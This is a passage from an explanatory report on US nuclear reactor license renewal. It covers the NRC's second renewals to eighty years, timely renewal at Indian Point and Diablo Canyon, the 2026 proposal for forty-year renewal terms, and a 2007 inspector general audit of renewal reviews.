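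The NRC's environmental proposal, published on July 7, 2026, goes further. According to *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026), it would limit reviews to impacts within the agency's authority, let applicants prepare environmental documents, set deadlines and page limits, and exempt more kinds of action from detailed review. When the NRC (2026) announced the plan, Chairman Nieh said that concentrating on impacts the agency can address would strengthen environmental protection. The comment period closed on August 21.

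The attorneys general of fourteen states, together with Harris County, Texas, asked the NRC to withdraw the plan. Their *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026) objects that the agency would count only effects with "a reasonable nexus" to radiological safety or national defense, compare a project only with doing nothing for most actions, and drop references to climate change. It also points out that the NRC's own analysis lists lost information and lower public confidence among the proposal's costs.

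Critics object most strongly to the NRC's new proposal to stop taking public comment on draft environmental statements. The NRC added that step for renewals in 1996 after people complained that generic findings would shut them out, and those findings would still settle most issues in advance. Anyone can comment on a draft without a lawyer, an expert or proof of standing, so the change would affect many people who could never get a contention admitted.

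### Other ways to be heard

The NRC says people can raise safety concerns about a plant at any time, though opponents often treat renewal as the public's main chance to be heard. Under section 2.206 of the NRC's rules, anyone can ask the agency to take enforcement action against an owner. The licensing board in the Oyster Creek case named this as the proper route for claims that a plant is breaking its current requirements. A person who thinks the requirements themselves are too weak can petition for a new rule, as Spano and Scarpelli did.

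An enforcement petition can address a present danger without waiting for the license to run out, and it can cover subjects that a renewal hearing excludes. But the NRC staff decide whether to act on it, and the petitioner does not become a party with a right to documents and a hearing. The staff's decision becomes final after 25 days unless the Commission chooses to review it, as the NRC noted in one case in April 2018.

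At a renewal hearing, the owner has to prove its case to judges who did not write the staff's review, and the losing side can appeal. Renewal is probably the public's best opportunity to dispute how an owner will manage the plant's aging. A resident who doubts the evacuation plan or the plant's management can petition the NRC, but has no right to a renewal hearing on either subject.

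## The second renewal, from sixty to eighty years

An owner whose license already runs to sixty years can apply for twenty more under Part 54, the same rule that governed the first renewal. In 2014 NRC staff proposed stricter requirements for this second renewal, but the Commission rejected them. Most of what an owner does differently the second time therefore comes from staff guidance, which is not binding.

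### The staff's four options

The staff put their proposal to the Commission on January 31, 2014, in a paper numbered SECY-14-0016. It offered four options, each of which included the changes in the one before it. Earls (2014), in *Subsequent License Renewal*, a set of slides for the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), set them out roughly as follows:

| Option | Changes to the rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
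| 2 | Minor clarifications, such as a direct reference to section 50.61a, the newer rule on thermal shock |
| 3 | Spell out what the NRC expects of a plant whose license runs out while its application is pending; add equipment for coping with large fires and explosions, and the portable equipment that owners acquired after Fukushima |
| 4 | For second renewals, require owners to keep aging programs effective and report degradation; shorten the period for filing; verify some original design parameters |

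The staff recommended Option 4. They had audited programs for managing aging at three plants already running past forty years. Owners had written the programs into their procedures but had not always recorded how they changed them, so the staff could not easily tell whether the programs had improved with experience. The staff explained this to the commissioners on May 8, 2014 (Julian, 2014, *Service of Commission Meeting Transcript*). Under Option 4, owners would have assessed their own programs and reported aging damage and certain changes to the NRC. The NRC already required similar self-assessments for fire protection and emergency preparedness.

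An owner may apply for renewal up to twenty years before its license expires, so it can apply for a second renewal as soon as the plant passes forty years. At that point, the owner has no experience with any program that starts only after forty years. For this reason, the staff wanted a shorter filing period but had not decided how short.

The idea of checking design parameters was the least developed. The staff worried that the water table, the weather or nearby industry might have changed since a plant's first license. NEI treated the check as a firm part of Option 4, but Bo Pham, the NRC branch chief who presented the plan, said it "wasn't a specific recommendation." A 2014 Nuclear Plant Journal article opposing the plan reported that the staff meant to check the parameters mainly outside renewal, and within it only if necessary.

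One staff member formally dissented because the paper did not include the option of requiring an upgraded probabilistic risk assessment with each second renewal application. The staff replied that such an assessment would be useful throughout a plant's life, not only after year sixty, which is true but is a reason to require one sooner.

### The industry's case for leaving the rule alone

NEI supported Option 1. In *NEI Comments on Issues Raised in SECY-14-0016*, Pietrangelo (2014) argued for the institute that the NRC had renewed 73 licenses under the existing rule, that its own staff called the process "sound," and that the staff had not estimated what their changes would cost or achieve.

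He also objected to the timing. The industry expected to file the first application in 2018 and needed about two years to prepare it, so the NRC would have had to finish a new rule by 2016. This was not a strong argument against the rule because, as Chairman Allison Macfarlane noted, no plant would need a second renewal until 2029. The industry wanted owners to file about ten years before their licenses expired to leave enough time for energy planning. That was reasonable, but the staff could have accommodated it within a somewhat shorter filing period.

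Pietrangelo's objection to the effectiveness requirement was better. He feared that whenever the staff revised their catalogue of aging problems, they could declare an approved program ineffective and impose a new one without meeting the backfit rule. The staff had not yet clearly defined "effective", and their own audits had concluded that it needed a better definition and more objective criteria.

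Earls asked on one slide why the NRC would wait fifteen or twenty years to apply the new requirements if they were important. That is a good argument against limiting them to second renewals, but it supports applying them to every plant immediately, and NEI wanted no new requirements at any stage.

At the meeting, Commissioner William Ostendorff asked Earls which existing regulation required owners to report their experience with aging. Earls pointed to the corrective action program. Under it, owners must record and fix problems, and NRC inspectors can examine the program. John Lubinski, head of the NRC's license renewal division, agreed that it was mandatory and worked well. But the corrective action program did not require owners to look for weaknesses in a program before something went wrong, or to send what they learned to the NRC. The industry shared much of that information with the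 agency voluntarily.

Commissioner Kristine Svinicki doubted that the gap mattered, because she could not think of any serious aging problem that the NRC lacked the power to address. The agency does have wide powers once it knows about a problem, but the staff's complaint was mostly about how the agency would learn of one.

### Lochbaum's three concerns

David Lochbaum spoke at the same meeting for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticized the NRC. He said running a reactor for sixty or even eighty years was not inherently unsafe. He also thought the aging programs were "pretty sound," except possibly for electrical equipment such as transformers and breakers, which seemed to be failing too often. He had three concerns, all about other parts of the system.

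Lochbaum first objected that some owners study only once how to reduce the harm from severe accidents. The owner of the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania did this study for its first license and did not have to repeat it at renewal. By then, he said, more people might live nearby, costs might have changed and someone might have invented a better safeguard. Two groups made a similar complaint in their unsuccessful lawsuit over the NRC's 2024 environmental rule.

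Lochbaum then compared Ginna, in New York, with Point Beach, a Wisconsin plant of similar design and age. The NRC had changed its renewal requirements between their applications, so Point Beach had to have a program for Alloy 600, a nickel alloy that can crack in reactor water, and Ginna did not. Earls answered that Ginna had adopted such a program anyway. Lochbaum replied that if Ginna's owner dropped it the next day, the NRC could not make the owner restore it. He was right that a plant's obligations should not depend on when its owner applied for renewal.

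Lochbaum's last concern was that the NRC renews licenses without checking that plants comply with their licensing bases. He cited Fort Calhoun, in Nebraska, which had restarted in late 2013 after two and a half years of repairs. Many of its design errors had gone unnoticed for decades. He went too far in saying that no plant in the country had ever been shown to comply, but Fort Calhoun was good evidence that inspectors could miss a great deal. He wanted the NRC to verify compliance either at renewal or through ordinary inspections. The NRC staff said they were already studying which of Fort Calhoun's problems their inspections should have caught.

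Lochbaum was less worried about unexpected forms of aging. He recalled that after cracks appeared in reactor nozzles at Oconee, in South Carolina, the NRC issued a bulletin in August 2001 that made every owner address the problem. The example is less reassuring than he suggested, because the NRC let Davis-Besse postpone the inspection that the bulletin prompted.

### The Commission's refusal

Commissioner George Apostolakis questioned whether a review of aging was enough for such a long period. By the end of a second renewal, he said, some designs could be ninety years old, and he doubted that the commissioners who adopted the two principles of renewal in 1991 had considered that. "Principles can change," he told the industry's witnesses. He pointed out that the NRC had licensed plants to withstand certain floods decades earlier and had not really looked at flooding again until Fukushima.

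Earls replied that owners had replaced many old parts with better ones. That is a fair answer about the parts, but new parts do not make a flood less likely. Svinicki thought that close attention to aging was the most relevant answer to anyone who asked whether an old plant should still be running. Apostolakis was not persuaded. He had been more impressed by a graph from one plant that showed its estimated risk of core damage falling over the years, along with the physical changes that had lowered it.

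After the meeting, the Commission asked the staff for a further briefing on whether to use guidance or a new rule, and on how oversight keeps licensing bases intact. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported Option 1, but the NRC's *Response to Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Regarding SECY-14-0016* (2014) records that the committee also called it important to validate the design basis of plants seeking a second renewal. The committee thought the NRC could do this with its existing tools and its reviews after Fukushima.

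The Commission rejected the proposed rulemaking in a memorandum of August 29, 2014. It told the staff to handle the contents of Options 2 and 3 through guidance, letters to owners and voluntary industry programs, and to add aging to the procedures for routine inspections. It gave no such instruction about the new requirements in Option 4.

V.C. Summer, in South Carolina, shows the effect on the filing period. Its original license ran until 2022, and its owner applied for a second renewal in August 2023, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC seeks public comment on V.C. Summer SLR*. The owner had run the plant past forty years for only about a year when it asked to run it to eighty. Owners had been using many of the aging programs for decades, as NEI could fairly point out, but the programs that start at year forty have the least history, and the staff had very little of it to review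 at Summer.

### Four unsettled technical questions

In the same memorandum the Commission named four technical issues that it wanted the staff to follow:

- embrittlement of reactor vessels at high neutron doses;
- cracking of irradiated metal inside the vessel and in the main cooling system;
- deterioration of concrete and containment structures;
- the condition of electrical cables and their ability to work in an accident.

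The staff were to tell the industry that it should "strive for satisfactory resolution" of these issues before the NRC began reviewing a second renewal. The instruction did not make resolution a condition of applying.

The NRC and the Department of Energy had recently asked 28 experts how likely various kinds of damage were within eighty years, and how well engineers could predict them. Lubinski, Pham and Gavrilas (2014), in *Briefing on Subsequent License Renewal*, summarized the answers:

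| Equipment | Well understood | Poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor vessel | Embrittlement by neutrons | Fatigue that the surrounding water makes worse |
| Piping and parts inside the vessel | Stress corrosion cracking in reactor water; corrosion of piping elsewhere in the plant | Effects of high neutron doses |
| Cables | Aging from heat and radiation | Long periods under water |
| Concrete | Damage from freezing and thawing | Long-term radiation; the alkali-silica reaction, which cracked concrete at Seabrook |

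The experts rated vessel embrittlement as well understood, but the Commission kept it on the list, and later research supports that decision. In 2022, NRC staff reported that the standard formula underestimates damage to plates and forgings at high doses, and the agency has not yet corrected the formula.

At the May 2014 meeting, Sherry Bernhoft of EPRI said that the industry had vessel data representing eighty years of operation. Richard Reister of the Department of Energy said that the data did not exist yet but would arrive before plants needed it. When Macfarlane pressed the point, Michael Gallagher of Exelon, which owned several reactors, said the data consisted of predictions and results from test reactors. A test reactor can expose steel to decades' worth of neutrons quickly, but the test may not reveal damage that takes decades to develop. Reister mentioned one such possibility, that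 elements other than copper could slowly gather in the steel and make it brittle late in a vessel's life.

Radiation can make the metal parts around the core crack, swell and lose toughness. The main problem with these parts was a shortage of data. Mirela Gavrilas, who managed NRC research on materials, said that existing tests covered only fairly low doses and that there was a limit to how much laboratories could speed up testing. The NRC and the industry planned to test metal that had received much higher doses in Zorita, a closed reactor in Spain.

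The evidence on irradiated concrete was more encouraging. Bernhoft said the doses expected by year eighty had no appreciable effect on the concrete's compressive strength, though researchers still had to test the highest doses. Scientists understood the chemistry of the reaction at Seabrook, but not how fast the damage would spread or how much it would weaken a structure.

Researchers wanted a measurement that would show whether old cable insulation could survive an accident, and they took samples from Zion, a closed plant in Illinois, to look for one. They also knew too little about cables in flooded underground ducts.

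### What the guidance adds

In 2017 the staff published GALL-SLR, a version of their GALL catalogue for second renewals, with a companion guide for reviewers. The NRC's *Status of Subsequent License Renewal Applications* describes GALL-SLR as the technical basis for accepting any aging program consistent with it.

Several of the additions address items on the 2014 list. The staff ask owners to monitor the neutron dose to the vessel through a separate program. The industry based its inspection plan for parts inside pressurized-water reactor vessels on sixty years of operation, so owners must analyze what to change for eighty. They must also determine whether the concrete near the vessel will receive enough radiation to weaken it. The cable programs cover underground instrument and control cables that may get wet, as well as power cables.

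These are sensible requests, but they leave much of the work to each owner. The staff believe owners can manage the remaining uncertainty with analysis and inspection, and have not waited for research to remove it. This is probably reasonable for cables, which owners can test and replace, but less so for the concrete that supports a reactor vessel, which workers can hardly reach.

The staff revised the catalogue and the companion guide in July 2025. The NRC's *License Renewal Progress* lists the revision among its measures for making reviews more efficient.

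One advantage of guidance, which NEI did not stress in 2014, is that a second renewal can bring an older plant up to date. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC considers renewing operating license for Ginna power plant* (2026) reports that the NRC accepted Ginna's second renewal application for review on July 16, 2026. The staff can now compare Ginna's programs with the current catalogue, which should remove the difference from Point Beach that bothered Lochbaum. But this comparison depended on Ginna applying, and twelve years had passed since Lochbaum raised the issue.

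### Turkey Point and Peach Bottom

In 2014 hardly anyone at the NRC or in the industry expected the environmental review for a second renewal to cause problems. The staff concluded that the existing generic environmental statement could cover a second renewal, and NEI agreed.

On that basis the NRC approved the first two plants to seek eighty years, Turkey Point in Florida in December 2019 and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in March 2020. The staff had relied on the generic statement's Category 1 findings. Opponents argued that the staff could not do this, because the regulation letting applicants use those findings referred only to an "initial" renewed license, but the Commission at first rejected the argument.

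In February 2022 the Commission reversed itself. In three orders, one for each plant and one for other second renewals, it held that the staff's environmental analysis was inadequate and that the 2013 statement alone could not settle the generic issues. It let the two plants keep their renewed licenses but cut the terms back to sixty years.

Neither plant had to stop running, because even the shortened licenses lasted into the 2030s. But the orders delayed second renewals for other owners. After renewing the licenses at Surry, in Virginia, in May 2021, the NRC approved no others until August 2024.

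The staff had proposed deleting the word "initial" and updating the statement. The Commission rejected that plan in February 2022 and asked for one that would fully analyze a second renewal. It approved a new plan that April, and the resulting rule took effect on September 5, 2024. According to the NRC, the new findings cover a first and a second renewal, so they stop at eighty years. The rule also requires a study of how climate change may affect the environment around each plant. The agency does not expect to start the next general update before fiscal year 2031.

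The NRC then restored the eighty-year terms at both plants. In its new statement, it still found that most impacts would be small, so the staff's original conclusions may well have been right. But the staff had not done the analysis that the law required, and the Commission recognized this only after opponents made a legal argument. The case also shows one benefit of deciding early, since the NRC had years to correct its mistake before either plant entered the disputed period.

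### Faster approvals

By June 2026, 25 reactors at 13 plants had received second renewals, according to the Department of Energy's *THE 80 CLUB* (2026). That is more than a quarter of the country's 94 commercial reactors. Joule Post's *25 US Nuclear Reactors Now Hold 80-Year Licenses After 16 Won Approval* (2026) reports that 16 of them won approval in the eighteen months to June, so the other nine won it in the previous five years. The NRC's figure of 18 reactors renewed in the year to May 2026 includes first renewals, such as Diablo Canyon's, so it is not comparable.

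Part of the increase came from applications that had been waiting for the environmental rule, but the NRC has also shortened its reviews. In December 2023 the Commission told the staff to return to completing reviews in eighteen months. In 2024 the staff began to vary the depth of each safety review, spending less effort where a program matched the guidance or resembled something they had already reviewed. They tried this on second renewals at Dresden, in Illinois, and in 2025 began using AI to streamline their safety evaluations.

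Robinson, in South Carolina, was the first plant to meet the tighter twelve-month limit in President Trump's executive order of May 2025. In April 2026, the NRC renewed its license until 2050 and called the review the fastest in the agency's history (NRC, 2026). Hatch, in Georgia, followed in June. World Nuclear News' *Georgia nuclear power plant cleared for 80-year operating life* (2026) reports that the NRC had accepted Hatch's application on June 20, 2025, so this review also took less than twelve months. Hatch's two reactors can now run until 2054 and 2058.

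A faster review need not be worse, because by 2026 the staff had read many versions of the same programs, and asking every owner the same questions has little value. But Robinson was not an obviously simple case, since its owner had twice delayed removing a capsule of vessel steel for testing. The new method also relies on knowing how well aging programs have worked at other plants. The reports the staff wanted to require in 2014 would have given them a more complete record of that.

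No American power reactor has run for sixty years, so nobody can yet compare these approvals with how reactors perform beyond that age. The oldest still operating, Nine Mile Point Unit 1 in New York, started in December 1969, according to the National Law Review. Its owner applied for a second renewal in March 2026. If the NRC approves the application and the reactor keeps running, it will pass sixty years at the end of 2029.

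## Length of terms, early applications and operation past expiry

How much an expiry date constrains a reactor's owner depends on how early the owner may apply for renewal, whether the reactor has to stop if the date arrives before the NRC has decided, and how many years a renewal adds. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to let owners apply at any point in their current term and to double the maximum length of a renewal.

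### The twenty-year window

Section 54.17(c) bars an owner from applying more than twenty years before its license expires, so the owner of a plant on its first license can apply from about year twenty. In *Filing a Renewed License Application* (2012), the NRC explained the twenty-year limit as a compromise. An owner needs enough operating history to know how its plant is aging, but it needs time to build a replacement if the NRC refuses. In 1991 the NRC had found that a new power station took ten to fourteen years to build, and the NRC's review would add to that.

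The NRC was answering a petition, PRM-54-6, that Raymond Shadis and Mary Lampert had filed in August 2010 on behalf of several groups, most of them in New England. They wanted the agency to halve the window to ten years, apply the new limit to pending applications, and stop work on renewals in the meantime. Their main example was Seabrook, whose owner had just applied twenty years ahead. They gave seven grounds:

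| Petitioners' argument | NRC's answer |
|---|---|
| The rule predates a wave of changes in plant ownership and a general shift from closing plants to extending them. | Nobody has shown that these changes harmed reviews or the management of aging. |
| People who live near the plant twenty years later will have had no hearing. | Present residents represent their interests, and later residents can petition the agency. |
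| Nobody can predict aging, the environment, energy alternatives or terrorism so far ahead. | Security has its own rules, and the other points fail for the reasons given below. |
| Parts fail more often late in life, so a plant in mid-life has little evidence of how it will age. | Twenty years of operation gives substantial evidence, and aging programs look for damage instead of just predicting it. |
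| Staff turnover and new owners make it hard to keep track of promises for twenty years. | The NRC turns promises it relies on into license conditions, and inspectors check them before the extra years begin. |
| Regulations will change before the extra years begin, and the plant will escape the new ones. | The licensing basis keeps changing after renewal, so new regulations still reach the plant where they apply. |
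| An early environmental review cannot consider future alternatives. | The law requires the agency to study only what it can reasonably foresee when it issues the license. |

The petitioners wrongly thought that the great majority of owners had applied within ten years of expiry. According to the NRC, the owners of 43 of the 61 reactors with renewed licenses had applied earlier than that, and the owners of nine reactors had received exemptions to apply even before the twenty-year window opened. The error hurt the petition's credibility, but the NRC's figures also made the question more important, because a ten-year limit would have changed the usual practice and not just prevented an unusual case.

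The NRC had a good answer on hearing rights. As one commenter pointed out, a first license also lasts forty years and gives no hearing to people who move in during year thirty. The comparison is weaker for evidence about aging, because the NRC has to issue a first license before the plant has any operating history but can wait for more of it before deciding on a renewal.

The agency argued that twenty years of operation would reveal any aging problem specific to a plant. Davis-Besse is a counterexample, since workers found the hole in its reactor vessel lid in roughly its twenty-fifth year. The petitioners had also cited the "bathtub curve," in which failures are common when equipment is new, rare in mid-life and common again in old age. The NRC replied that the curve would apply only to a plant without programs to manage aging. That assumes the programs will work, and later operating experience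 would show whether they do.

Early applications have safety advantages because they give an owner more time to slow the embrittlement of a reactor vessel and give the NRC more time to correct mistakes like the one at Turkey Point.

The planning argument supports a window of about sixteen years, which allows fourteen for the slowest kind of replacement and the roughly two that the NRC said it typically needed for a review without a hearing. Of the two proposals, ten years would therefore have been too short, and twenty was longer than necessary.

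All five commissioners voted to deny the petition in April 2012. In the votes attached to the NRC's *Denial of Petition for Rulemaking Requesting Amendments to 10 CFR Part 54* (2012), Chairman Gregory Jaczko wrote that it raised "some interesting concerns (some of which I share)." He did not say which ones, and he voted to deny it because the Commission had examined many of the issues when it first wrote the rule. This was a fair response to a petition with little new evidence, but by 2012 the NRC had a good deal of experience with renewal and could have examined the question itself. Two years later, its staff wanted a shorter window for second renewals.

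### When the date arrives before a decision

Under section 2.109(b) of the NRC's rules, if a reactor's owner files a sufficient renewal application at least five years before its license is due to expire, the license stays in force until the agency makes a final decision, so the reactor can keep running past the expiry date. This arrangement, known as timely renewal, applies a general principle of the Administrative Procedure Act, which protects holders of federal licenses for continuing activities from losing them because an agency was slow.

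The old license's conditions still apply during this time. NRC inspectors continue their work, and the agency can still order changes or a shutdown. If the agency's final decision is to refuse renewal, the reactor must shut down. The rule sets no limit on how long the wait may last. An owner who files less than five years before expiry does not get this protection and must shut the reactor down on the expiry date if the NRC has not renewed the license by then.

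Two plants show how this works in practice:

| Reactor | Application | Original expiry date | Renewal | Time past the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Point 2 | April 2007 | September 2013 | September 2018 | About 5 years |
| Indian Point 3 | April 2007 | December 2015 | September 2018 | About 2 years 9 months |
| Diablo Canyon 1 | November 2023 | November 2024 | April 2026 | 17 months |
| Diablo Canyon 2 | November 2023 | August 2025 | April 2026 | 7 months |

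Entergy, which owned the Indian Point reactors, met the five-year deadline for both. New York State and the environmental group Riverkeeper fought the application before a licensing board. In 2010 the state also refused a water-quality certificate that Entergy needed for renewal. Both licenses expired before the dispute ended. Entergy started its promised aging programs when Unit 2's license reached its expiry date, although the NRC had not yet issued a renewed license requiring them.

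In January 2017 Entergy agreed to close Unit 2 by 2020 and Unit 3 by 2021, and the state and Riverkeeper agreed to drop their challenges. The NRC then renewed the licenses for shorter terms than Entergy had originally sought, ending in 2024 and 2025. The reactors closed on the agreed schedule, before either renewed license ran out.

Neither reactor at Indian Point stopped when its original license expired, but the expiry dates probably helped to close the plant. Because Entergy needed a renewal, New York could withhold a certificate and contest the case, and it could offer to stop doing both. Low electricity prices also contributed by making the plant less worth defending. The closure resulted more from bargaining than from any NRC finding that the reactors were unsafe.

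PG&E, the owner of Diablo Canyon, missed the five-year deadline. It had applied for renewal in 2009 but later agreed to close the plant when its licenses expired, and it withdrew the application in 2018. In 2022 California passed a law to keep the plant open, but the deadlines for timely renewal had passed in 2019 for Unit 1 and 2020 for Unit 2. PG&E asked the NRC to resume reviewing the old application, and the agency refused. But in March 2023 the NRC exempted PG&E from the five-year rule on condition that the company file a new application by the end of that year.

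The NRC reasoned that the five-year rule exists to give its staff time for a review, and that California's need for reliable electricity justified an exception. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace and other groups challenged the exemption, but the Ninth Circuit upheld it in April 2024.

The exemption is understandable, since PG&E missed the deadline because it was carrying out a closure plan that the state had supported. But granting it went against the deadline's purpose. PG&E filed less than a year before Unit 1's license expired, and reviews then took at least eighteen months, so the exemption made it almost certain that the reactor would pass its expiry date without a decision on renewal. This happened in November 2024, with Capsule B, the long-delayed sample of vessel steel, still inside the reactor.

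None of the four reactors had to stop on its expiry date. The date did make the owners apply for renewal, which required them to analyze how their plants were aging and gave opponents a chance to ask for a hearing. But the extra years could begin before anyone had finished judging those analyses. The date would have forced a reactor to shut down only if its owner applied late, and when Diablo Canyon's owner did so, the NRC waived the application deadline.

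Timely renewal is still better than a strict cutoff. Without it, a slow review could close a safe plant, and opponents could win by prolonging a hearing. But it doesn't limit how long a reactor can run after its license expires while the review continues. The NRC could require an interim finding on the most important aging programs if a reactor ran more than, say, a year past expiration. It has not proposed this, although one-year reviews should make long waits less common.

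### The proposal for forty-year renewals

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, directed the NRC to reconsider how long renewed licenses last and to "extend that period as appropriate based on available technological and safety data." The order did not specify a length, and the NRC responded with a maximum of forty years as part of a much larger rule on reactor licensing.

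| Current license runs to | End of next renewal under current rule | End of next renewal under proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Year 40 | Year 60 | Year 80 |
| Year 60 | Year 80 | Year 100 |
| Year 80 | Year 100 | Year 120 |

When the Commission set the twenty-year limit in 1991, it wanted "a useful opportunity to validate and reassess" what engineers knew about aging. It said it might revisit the limit once it had more experience and more confidence in owners' programs. The NRC now believes it has both. It says owners are finding and fixing aging problems in time, and it knows of no fundamental gap in the understanding of aging that owners have been unable to deal with. It also argues that a renewed license never guaranteed that a plant would last its full term. The aging programs are meant to find damage before it becomes dangerous, whatever the end date.

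The case for letting plants run from forty to eighty years on one renewal is reasonable, because the NRC's current guidance for second renewals already covers eighty years, but the case for approving a hundred years is much weaker. No American power reactor has run for sixty years, so the experience the NRC cites comes almost entirely from the first two decades after year forty. The agency acknowledges that its catalogue of aging problems and its generic environmental findings stop at eighty years. Owners who want to run plants longer would have to check the guidance for gaps and fill any they find.

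A longer term would also make the renewal review less useful for bringing old plants up to date. Differences like the one between Ginna and Point Beach could last twice as long before a review exposed them. The schedule for testing capsules of vessel steel depends on when the license ends, so the owner of a plant licensed for a hundred years could wait for two hundred years' worth of neutrons before the last test, unless the NRC finishes its separate rule on testing first.

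In August 2026 members of the public asked whether longer terms would mean longer reviews. Michele Sampson, an NRC deputy director, replied that the staff still meant to finish in about a year if the application was good, but that complications could slow a review, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). A year may be enough to review a renewal to eighty years, which the staff have now done many times, but nobody has yet reviewed a plant for a hundred years of operation.

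### Earlier applications and a delayed license

The NRC would also abolish the twenty-year window. An owner could apply for a first renewal at any time during the first license, and for a later renewal at any time during the current period of extended operation. The agency says this would let owners coordinate applications across several plants. It has already exempted some owners from the window because similar plants had been running long enough to show how the same materials age.

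Evidence from similar plants substitutes well for a plant's own history when the design is old and common, but poorly when the design is new and uses unfamiliar materials. The NRC recognizes this and would expect the owner of such a new reactor to explain how it will handle the uncertainties. But an explanation written in year five cannot include what the owner would have learned by year thirty, and waiting would only inconvenience the owner.

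The two changes together would require a different kind of license. Currently, a renewed license replaces the old one immediately. It covers the remainder of the old term plus up to twenty more years, and the twenty-year window keeps the total within the Atomic Energy Act's forty-year limit. A forty-year extension added to any remaining years would exceed that limit. The NRC therefore proposes a "tack-on" license, which would take effect only when the old one ended.

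A tack-on license fits the Act's wording, which allows renewal "upon the expiration" of the earlier term. Its practical effect is odd, though, because in 1991 the NRC refused to read the Act as allowing it to extend a new license almost immediately. Under the proposal, the owner of a five-year-old reactor could obtain a second license that ended seventy-five years later. Neither license would exceed the limit, but the NRC would have decided on renewal thirty-five years before the extra operation began.

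The delay would also weaken the conditions attached to renewal. The NRC now uses the renewed license to make owners start new aging programs before the extra years begin. It could not do this with a license that was not yet in force, so it has asked the public for other ways to make those promises binding. The NRC would require owners to update the renewed license to match the plant's current licensing basis before it took effect, but this update would not be a new review of whether the aging programs were good enough.

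### Risk-informed reviews and fewer records

Owners must currently review every passive, long-lived part within the scope of renewal, however little it contributes to the risk of an accident. The NRC would let them propose alternatives based on risk or measured performance, both for choosing which parts to review and for showing that they will manage aging. The agency rejected this approach in 1995, but says that risk assessments now have better standards and data and that its own reviews of them have improved.

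Risk assessments tend to rate pipes, walls and vessels as low in importance because they have rarely failed. The NRC warns that past reliability does not guarantee future performance, since new kinds of damage may appear and known kinds may speed up. It would therefore not let an owner drop parts from the review just because they had been reliable so far. The change could move effort from trivial parts to important ones if reviewers enforce this restriction. Otherwise, owners could use parts' good record from earlier years to avoid inspecting them when they are old.

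The paperwork cuts are mostly harmless. Owners would no longer have to separately list exemptions that depend on time-limited calculations, because they must evaluate those calculations anyway. They would also no longer need a section on changes to technical specifications, which renewals very rarely require.

### Early site permits

The NRC proposes to abolish the expiry date for early site permits, which settle most questions about whether a site is suitable for a reactor before a company applies to build one. A permit now lasts up to twenty years, and the holder can renew it. The NRC has issued six since it created the system in 1989. Two are nearly twenty years old, and no company has yet used either in an application to build a reactor. Nuclear News reported in August 2026 that Dominion is seeking a twenty-year renewal of the permit for its North Anna site in Virginia.

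The NRC argues that the fixed date makes holders update their permits at an arbitrary time, whether or not they are ready to build. Under its proposal the permit would continue indefinitely, but some of the findings behind it would be final for only twenty years, meaning that the company could rely on them in a later application without proving them again. These include findings about earthquakes, weather, water, geology, population, nearby industrial or military sites, and the environment. The holder could update the information at any time and get another twenty years. Otherwise, anyone applying to build a reactor after that period would have to address those subjects again.

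This design is sensible because the information expires instead of the permission. The NRC can safely let an unused permit last forever, since the holder must get another license before it can run a reactor. An operating license has no later checkpoint of that kind.

The proposal also shows an inconsistency in the NRC's approach. When a company wants to build a reactor, the agency considers twenty-year-old findings about population and flooding too old to rely on. Yet it would renew the license of a reactor on the same site for forty years without reopening those subjects in the safety review. The agency's usual reason is that continuing oversight covers such changes at operating plants.

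The NRC could apply the same design to operating licenses. A renewed license could last forty years, while the aging analyses behind it would expire after twenty unless the owner updated them and the NRC agreed. This would avoid a full application and keep the reassessment that the Commission wanted in 1991.

The executive order mentions only renewed licenses, but the NRC also cites it as a reason for changing early site permits and for lengthening manufacturing licenses from fifteen years to forty. A manufacturing license lets a company build reactors in a factory, and the NRC has never issued one under the current rules.

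### Objections and the status of the rule

Eleven state attorneys general asked the NRC to withdraw the proposal. In *Comments of the Attorneys General of Illinois, California, New Mexico, Washington, Colorado* (2026), they argue that longer terms and permits without end dates would lock in decisions for generations, giving communities fewer chances to take part and less leverage to make owners keep their promises. They also object that longer operation would produce more spent fuel while the country has no permanent place to store it.

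Their point about leverage is well founded, as Indian Point shows. Doubling the term would roughly halve how often an owner had to come back and defend its plans. Other parts of their case are weaker. They refer to "automatically extended operations," but an owner would still have to apply and get the NRC's approval. And two twenty-year renewals would produce as much spent fuel as one forty-year renewal.

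One of the attorneys general's own examples suggests that residents have less to lose than the comments imply, because a renewal every twenty years does not help them much if the review excludes what they want to discuss. In the Indian Point case, local people offered evidence that poverty and language barriers would make evacuation harder. According to the attorneys general, the NRC decided in 2015 that it could rely on generic findings from 1996.

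The attorneys general have a strong complaint about the time allowed for comment. The NRC gave the public 45 days to read a proposal of more than 550 pages, while it was also taking comments on three related rules. In 2024 it had allowed 120 days for a 211-page proposal. It refused every request for more time and did not explain why it was "unable" to agree. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, was among those that asked, requesting another 30 days. Summarizing the group's later comment, McGuire wrote that the NRC must keep enough guardrails to protect health and the environment.

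Comments closed on August 31, and Nuclear News reported that the agency expected to post the final rule in December. In late October, a different rule, which lets applicants use test data from government reactor projects, became the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order, according to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026). The agency does not appear to have issued the final renewal changes by early December 2026, so the twenty-year window and the twenty-year limit on renewals still apply.

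## Evidence on what renewal reviews find

The NRC argues for a narrow renewal review, and now for longer gaps between reviews, on the assumption that ordinary oversight finds most problems anyway. Nobody has tested that assumption directly, but in September 2007 the agency's inspector general published an audit of how well the staff were reviewing renewals.

### The 2007 audit

For the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s License Renewal Program* (2007), a team took 13 applications filed between 2000 and early 2006 and chose 11 aging programs to follow through them. It read what the staff had written about each program's "operating experience," meaning how well the program had worked so far. This gave 458 passages, which the team rated:

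| What the passage contained | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, independent support for the staff's conclusion | 11 | 2.4% |
| Information from the owner, or a method limited to reading the application and interviewing plant employees | 288 | 62.9% |
| No account of the method, or no specific support for the conclusion | 159 | 34.7% |

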